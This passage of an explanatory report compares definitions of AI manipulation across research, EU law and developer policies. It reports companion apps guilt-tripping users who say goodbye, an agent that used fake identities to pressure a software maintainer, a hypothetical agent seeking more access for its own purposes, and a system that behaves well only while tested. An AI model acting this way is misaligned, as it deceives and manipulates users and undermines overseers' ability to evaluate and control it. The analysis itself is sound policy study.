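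Jongepier and Klenk also discuss a kind of vagueness that may explain why careful labellers disagree. Several conditions can affect whether a term applies, with no sharp line between the combinations that are enough and those that aren't. One student may flag a dialogue because the speaker hides something, while another may pass it because nobody gets hurt, and neither has misunderstood the word. More training could make them agree, but only if the trainers chose where to draw the line.

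### Farewells in companion apps

Two raters can agree almost perfectly if the definition is specific enough. De Freitas and colleagues had GPT-4o say goodbye to six companion apps and asked raters to look for particular tactics in the replies. The raters' agreement (alpha) ranged from 0.91 to 1 across the apps. The researchers then analysed only the replies on which both raters agreed.

| App | Replies with a manipulative tactic |
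|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The 37% average covers the first five apps, and including Flourish lowers it to 31%. The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. About a fifth of these replies implied that the app would suffer from neglect, and 13% used language of physical or coercive restraint, as if the user could not leave.

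This is a process-based definition, and the high agreement shows that evaluators can apply one. Agreement is high partly because raters know from the user's goodbye where to look and what the user wants. A companion app that discourages someone from seeing her friends over several weeks would be much harder to label. High agreement also doesn't show that the list is right, since raters would agree just as well on features unrelated to manipulation, such as whether a reply contains a question mark.

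The researchers could not observe harm, because the departing user was a program. They also could not observe an incentive in the sense of a training reward, because they studied the apps from outside. Flourish shows that a companion app need not behave this way, but not whether the other apps differ from it in reward, instructions or training text. Testing for intent would require further conversations in which the user has already decided to stay.

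### What outsiders and developers can see

A recommender system is harder for an outsider to test than a companion app, which anyone can message to see how it answers. The recommender's influence may build up over months, through thousands of choices about what to show. A researcher who opens a new account can record the recommendations, but this doesn't show whether they change anyone's opinions. To measure influence on real people, she would need to know what the system showed them and how they responded, and preferably to give some of them a different feed at random.

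The platform controls all of this and, as Carroll and colleagues point out, has little reason to share it. The problem is milder for chatbots, but Kran and colleagues still could not systematically test finished products whose private instructions affect what the chatbot writes.

Developers have better records than outsiders. Sharma and colleagues, for example, used real conversations for Anthropic's 2026 analysis of disempowerment. A developer also knows how it trained the model, so it can look for incentives that outsiders have to guess at. But even developers can miss harmful outcomes, because a transcript usually ends with the conversation. If a chatbot encourages a user to leave her job, the developer may never learn whether she did, or whether she was later glad of it.

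### An attempt that failed

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, reported that an agent under test had used fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer. The maintainer, who decides which changes go into a shared program, refused.

An outcome-based definition does not cover the case, because the agent did not get the maintainer to do anything harmful. Kenton and colleagues' definition excludes all failed attempts, so it does not cover the case either. A process-based definition does, because false identities and pressure are objectionable ways of influencing someone whether or not they work.

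*Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (2024) counts influence as manipulation only if it succeeds, but calls a practice manipulative to the extent that it is likely to succeed in exploiting someone's vulnerabilities. The influencer must aim at a particular outcome, and must either intend some part of the influence to stay hidden or not care whether it does. By these definitions, the agent probably behaved manipulatively without manipulating anyone. How manipulative it was depends on how often such tactics would work on maintainers, and one refusal is weak evidence about that.

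To apply an incentive-based definition, an evaluator would need to know what the agent's training had rewarded. If it had rewarded completing tasks, and people sometimes obstructed those tasks, the agent may have had an incentive to win them over. But the agent could have the same incentive to make a polite request under its own name, so the incentive would not explain what was wrong with the fake identities.

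Under an intent-based definition, the episode counts as manipulation if the agent adopted the identities because they would make the maintainer more likely to agree. Its written reasoning might suggest why it adopted them. Testers could also repeat the episode with a simulated maintainer who has already agreed, and see whether the agent still invents people. They would need to check its instructions too, to see whether anyone had told it to use false names.

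Labellers might have trouble with this case even with an excellent definition. Someone reading the messages one at a time could take them for ordinary requests from several people. The deception becomes clear only to a reader who knows that a single agent wrote them all.

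## How laws and developers' policies define manipulation

A regulator who heard about the agent with the fake identities would have to decide whether anyone had broken a rule, even if labellers disagreed about the messages. Several laws and company policies contain definitions for decisions like this. One of the most detailed is in Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025. A German regulator's guide, the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, lists four conditions for the ban:

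1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour.
4. This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The ban therefore requires both a manipulative process and a bad outcome, or at least a likely one.

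### How the EU's ban took shape

The first draft, from 2021, was much narrower. The negotiators widened it in stages.

| Version | Techniques | Link to behaviour | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 draft | Subliminal | Used "in order to" distort it | Physical or psychological |
| December 2022 draft | Subliminal | Objective or effect | Physical or psychological |
| Spring 2023 draft | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive | Objective or effect | Significant |
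| Final text (2024) | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive | Objective or effect | Significant |

The spring 2023 wording, given in the law firm Taylor Wessing's summary *AI Act* (2023), also added that the technique must work by "appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision". The final text keeps this condition.

Critics objected to the word "subliminal" for opposite reasons. Grady (2022), in *EU's AI Act Resurrects Subliminal Messaging Panic*, argued that the draft rested on unfounded fears of mind control, that other laws already protected people, and that the ban would hold back legitimate uses of AI. But if flashing hidden images at people has little effect, banning it would mainly be useless.

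The bigger problem was that the draft left out much manipulation that isn't subliminal. The Future of Life Institute (2022), a non-profit, gave the example of YouTube's autoplay, which it thought exploited users' vulnerabilities to keep them watching mindlessly. Autoplay isn't subliminal in the usual sense, because everyone can see the next video start. Most of what Susser and colleagues call hidden influence isn't subliminal either. For example, a user can read every word of an advert without knowing that a system chose it because she seemed lonely.

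The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in 2025, deal with this partly by interpreting "subliminal" broadly. A technique can qualify if people are unaware of the influence, of how it works, or of its effects on their decisions or opinions. This makes the term more useful, but it also covers a great deal, because any one of the three is enough. For example, shoppers can hear slow music in a supermarket without realising that it makes them linger. The ban's other conditions therefore have to exclude ordinary commercial practices.

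The first draft covered only physical or psychological harm, so it would not have applied to a chatbot that talked people out of their savings unless it also injured them or damaged their mental health. The later wording refers to significant harm, which the European Commission takes to include financial and economic harm. The Commission gives the example of a chatbot that sells fraudulent products.

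### Whether anyone has to intend it

The European Commission interprets "purposefully manipulative" techniques as those that "are designed or objectively aim to influence" behaviour in a way that undermines a person's autonomy. Although the phrase sounds intent-based, nobody has to intend harm, and the ban can apply to a system that manipulates people without any human wanting it to. The Commission's guidelines mention two ways this could happen: the training data may contain many examples of manipulation, or a system may learn that manipulation wins approval from the people who rate it. They cite Carroll and colleagues for the first.

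The third condition is similarly met if the provider intends to distort behaviour, but the effect alone can also be enough. The objective can also be one that the system pursues without anyone having explicitly programmed it. In the Commission's example, a company builds a well-being chatbot to encourage healthy habits, but the chatbot exploits users' vulnerabilities and pushes some of them to exercise without rest or water. If the company has not taken suitable precautions and a heart attack is a foreseeable result, the ban applies even though the company did not intend the harm.

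An exception makes intent partly relevant again. The European Commission does not consider a technique purposefully manipulative if the manipulation is "merely incidental" and the company took appropriate steps against reasonably likely harms. A chatbot that sometimes invents facts may likewise fall outside the ban if the company has warned users, added safeguards and kept it out of sensitive areas such as health and elections.

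It is unclear whether the ban would cover a companion model that copies guilt trips from novels. The model learned them from its training data, which suggests that the ban could apply, but its developer might call them incidental. The answer would probably depend on what the developer could have foreseen and what it did about it. This test is closer to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of blameworthiness than to their definition of intent, and it requires judging how careful a developer should be.

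Financial laws differ on whether manipulation requires intent, a question that also arises for AI. In the United States, the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 forbids a series of trades that moves a share's price if the trader's purpose is to induce others to buy or sell. In the United Kingdom, the civil rules on market abuse cover trades and orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. Under these rules, the regulator does not have to prove that the trader meant to mislead anyone, although the criminal offences do depend on the person's state of mind.

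Suppose a trading program learns that it can push a price up by placing large orders and cancelling them a second later. Under the American rule, whoever brings the case has to show a purpose, and decide whether to look for it in the program, its developer or the firm that used it. Under the British rule, a regulator can start from the orders. Intent still matters there, because the usual reason for calling the program's orders misleading is that it was never going to let them go through. An order that a trader cancels because the news has changed sends no false signal.

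The EU's ban on AI manipulation is closer to the British rule about intent, but it adds a threshold of harm. A rule about effects is also easier to apply to a financial market, where every order and price is recorded, than to a chatbot, because there is no record of what a user would have decided if the chatbot had said something else.

### Lawful persuasion

The ban does not apply to what the European Commission calls lawful persuasion. The Commission describes persuasion as transparent and says it gives people accurate, relevant information and may appeal to emotions as well as reason. It says manipulation mostly uses covert techniques, often exploits psychological weaknesses, and often benefits the manipulator at the person's expense. Citing recital 29, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, the Commission accepts that someone can be aware of an attempt to influence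 her and still be unable to resist it. Guilt trips and nagging could therefore count as manipulation even though they are not hidden.

Consent can also make a suspicious technique permissible. A language-learning app may use subliminal techniques if it is open about them and users freely agree. The Commission requires that consent be free and informed, so an authority has to look at how the app obtained it.

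The European Commission says an informed decision requires understanding the relevant information, including the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system may affect the person's behaviour. Few people understand all of this when they choose a film or a phone contract. An authority must therefore ask how far the technique reduced the person's ability to make an informed decision, not just whether the decision was informed. It must also judge which information was relevant.

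The Commission suggests borrowing a standard from EU consumer law, based on how a practice would affect an average consumer who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. Courts and authorities use their own judgement to determine how such a consumer would typically react, rather than counting how many people the practice misleads. Under the same body of law, accurate information can be misleading if a company presents it in a distorting way, which would help with cases such as true stories about plane crashes.

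The average user's experience is a poor guide when a system treats each person differently. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to behave badly only with the 2% of simulated users who were vulnerable to it, so the average user would have had little reason to complain. The European Commission allows for this by saying that an authority may instead consider how a system affects specific individuals. That is sensible, but the authority would need to identify those individuals, and perhaps only the company has the conversations needed to do so.

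### When harm is significant

The European Commission says that authorities should interpret the ban narrowly, because violations interfere most with other people's freedoms and lead to the Act's highest fines. These can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban is narrow largely because it requires significant harm. Whether harm is significant depends on factors such as how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts. Bruises and temporary discomfort are normally not enough.

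One of the Commission's examples is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. Quitting may be stressful and uncomfortable, but the health benefits outweigh this, so the chatbot is unlikely to do significant harm and the ban does not apply. The Commission lists the chatbot under manipulative, deceptive and exploitative systems that are not likely to cause such harm. It therefore accepts, as Kenton and colleagues do, that manipulation can be good for people, and uses the harm condition to decide which manipulation is illegal.

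The guidelines slightly weaken the example by adding that the chatbot makes no hidden attempt to influence people beyond promoting healthy habits. A subliminal technique is a hidden attempt to influence people, whatever its purpose. If a harmless purpose made the technique less hidden, the conditions about process and outcome would no longer be separate.

It is harder to tell whether the ban covers companion apps. An app that acts human to keep users engaged is outside the ban unless it is likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment and dependency. The farewells that De Freitas and colleagues recorded may well use manipulative techniques, but keeping someone online for five more minutes is not significant harm. Keeping them online every night for a year might be, and the European Commission counts harm that builds up over time.

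The guidelines are less clear about harm spread thinly across many people. They treat the number of people affected as relevant, but also say that the effect on individuals must always be "material and significant". An app that wastes a minute a day for each of its 10 million users would probably be allowed. A system that moved a million votes by misleading people about a tax policy might be allowed too, if no single voter lost much. The guidelines mention damage to society mainly as something that can accompany harm to individuals, which seems a serious omission if the concern is elections.

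EU consumer law covers some manipulation that the AI Act does not. It has no threshold of significant harm, so a guilt trip that leads a user to renew a subscription could break it without breaching the AI Act. Article 5(1)(b) of the Act separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. This ban requires significant harm but not an impaired ability to make an informed decision, since the people it protects may already find such decisions difficult. One example is a toy that rewards a child for climbing furniture and handling sharp objects. Loneliness does not count as a specific social situation, because anyone can be lonely, so a companion app that exploits it would have to come under Article 5(1)(a).

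The ban can cover a system that has not yet caused harm if its techniques are reasonably likely to distort behaviour and cause significant harm. The law therefore handles failed attempts better than a definition that requires an actual bad outcome. For example, an agent's use of false identities can still be harmful if it fools only one maintainer in ten.

### Large populations and important decisions

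Another part of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out one way to do this. The European Commission's Q&A describes the Code as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers who follow the Code must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

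The Code describes harmful manipulation as the risk of enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The distortion must come from targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The risk is greatest in longer conversations and when people don't know about the influence or can't reasonably detect it, but the influence doesn't have to be covert.

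This definition is based mainly on scale. A system that slightly misleads 20 million voters could be a systemic risk even if it doesn't significantly harm any one of them, so the Code covers much of what the Article 5 ban seems to miss. But a chatbot that ruins one ordinary person's life could violate Article 5 without being a systemic risk.

Its list of means includes persuasion, so the distinction between manipulation and honest argument depends mainly on the word "distortion". If a government used a model to explain a vaccine to every citizen, and millions changed their minds, a developer could say the model had corrected people's beliefs, not distorted them. Most of us would agree. But on a disputed question such as nuclear power, people who disagree about the facts would also disagree about which campaign distorted people's beliefs.

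The *Code of Practice for GPAI* also lists possible sources of risk, in much more neutral terms. It tells developers to consider a model's capabilities "to manipulate, persuade, or deceive" without saying that using them is wrong. Elsewhere it lists the tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways. The document thus describes what to examine broadly and the risk itself more narrowly, which is roughly how a security-motivated definition is supposed to work.

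Developers still have to turn this into tests. The Code calls for reproducible evaluations and suggests reporting how far human annotators agree, which would reveal the kind of disagreement found in the labelling studies. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, a taskforce of companies that signed the Code has discussed how to identify scenarios of harmful manipulation. This needs discussion because the description does not specify how large a population must be or whose decisions are high-stakes.

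### Developers' own rules

Google DeepMind has a definition for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), in the version of April 2026, sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if three things are true:

- It can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" over the course of its interactions with people.
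- It can do so in high-stakes contexts that the company has identified.
- The result could reasonably be additional expected harm at a severe scale.

The company calls this level exploratory and says it may change substantially. The level assumes that the model has "manipulative capabilities", but the framework's glossary doesn't define manipulation. In practice, the definition depends on effect and scale. A model that changed people's minds with accurate facts might reach the level if someone could use it to do enormous harm. A model that constantly tried to make people feel guilty would not reach it if it never persuaded anyone.

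The company's tests cover more than the level does. Google DeepMind (2026) measures both efficacy (whether a model changes people's beliefs and behaviour) and propensity (how often it uses manipulative cues). Efficacy is more relevant to the level. But the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues measured changes in belief about invented funds and supplements, so the harm that the same ability would do in a real election or financial panic has to be estimated separately.

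"Additional" harm means harm beyond what would happen without generative AI. If fraudsters would steal £100 million using ordinary scripts and £130 million using a generative AI model, only the extra £30 million counts. This baseline is clearer than most, though nobody can observe it once generative AI is used everywhere.

The Google DeepMind framework also allows the company to consider what other public models can do when it decides whether to release a model that has reached the level. If those models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards, one more release may add little risk. The argument is reasonable for one release, but if every developer uses it, each can excuse its own release by citing the others' models. The framework acknowledges part of this problem when it says that some safeguards are much less useful unless the whole industry adopts them.

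In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category in its Preparedness Framework, which sets thresholds for severe risks, and left the subject to other policies. One of these is the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave. The 2025 versions forbid a model from steering users to pursue its own agenda, and list psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts and selective emphasis among the ways it might do so. This rule depends less on harm than on whose aim the influence serves, so it is closest to an intent-based definition.

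The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 defines manipulation mostly by the methods used to influence someone. Under this definition, Claude should not use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's rational agency. Claude may appeal to emotions or self-interest only if the appeal is accurate and relevant. The constitution also says that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable telling the person how it is influencing them. This is a test of covertness that a model can apply to itself without knowing what the person has noticed.

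These definitions differ partly because they serve different purposes. A model deciding what to write next can consider its methods and aims, but it has to choose before anyone can observe whether millions of people are harmed. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to estimate the damage it could do. Google DeepMind's level would be a poor rule of conduct because it would permit any guilt trip that did not contribute to large-scale harm.

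### Smoking and access

Two of the six cases from the first section show how much the definitions differ. In one, a chatbot shows a smoker frightening pictures of what smoking does, and he quits. In the other, an AI agent gives its overseer honest, sound reasons for granting it more access, which it wants for its own purposes.

| Rule | Frightening pictures | Honest request for more access |
|---|---|---|
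| Article 5(1)(a) | Not banned, because it does no significant harm | Not banned, because the agent uses no manipulative technique |
| *Code of Practice for GPAI* | No for one smoker; for a national campaign, only if it distorts beliefs or behaviour | Not manipulation, but possibly loss of control |
| Google DeepMind's framework | No, because it does no severe harm | Not under the manipulation level |
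| OpenAI's Model Spec | No, if the smoker asked for help | Yes, because the agent is pursuing its own agenda |
| Anthropic's constitution | No, if the fear is accurate and relevant | Not manipulation, but other rules on safety apply |

All five can permit the pictures, though for different reasons, while Kenton and colleagues' definition counts them as manipulation if fear bypasses deliberation. The constitution's reason is the hardest to apply, because someone has to judge how much fear smoking warrants. That is fairly easy for photographs of diseased lungs. It would be harder if the chatbot told a man who smokes one cigarette a month that he was abandoning his children.

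Of the five rules, only the Model Spec's treats the request for access itself as the forbidden kind of influence. The rule applies because, in this example, the agent is assumed to have purposes of its own. If the agent wanted access only to finish its user's task, the rule would allow the same words, and an evaluator reading the conversation might not be able to tell which purpose the agent had.

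The European Commission gives the example of an AI system that recognises when someone is testing it, behaves well until the test is over, and then resumes its bad behaviour. The Commission calls this deceptive and says the EU AI Act may prohibit it if significant harm is reasonably likely. But the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a company puts a system on the market or into service, so the ban may not cover an agent that deceives an engineer while its developer is still building it.

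Google DeepMind's framework has a separate level for models that understand their situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that the company can no longer rule out their significantly undermining human control. Applying that level doesn't require deciding whether the model's arguments were manipulative.
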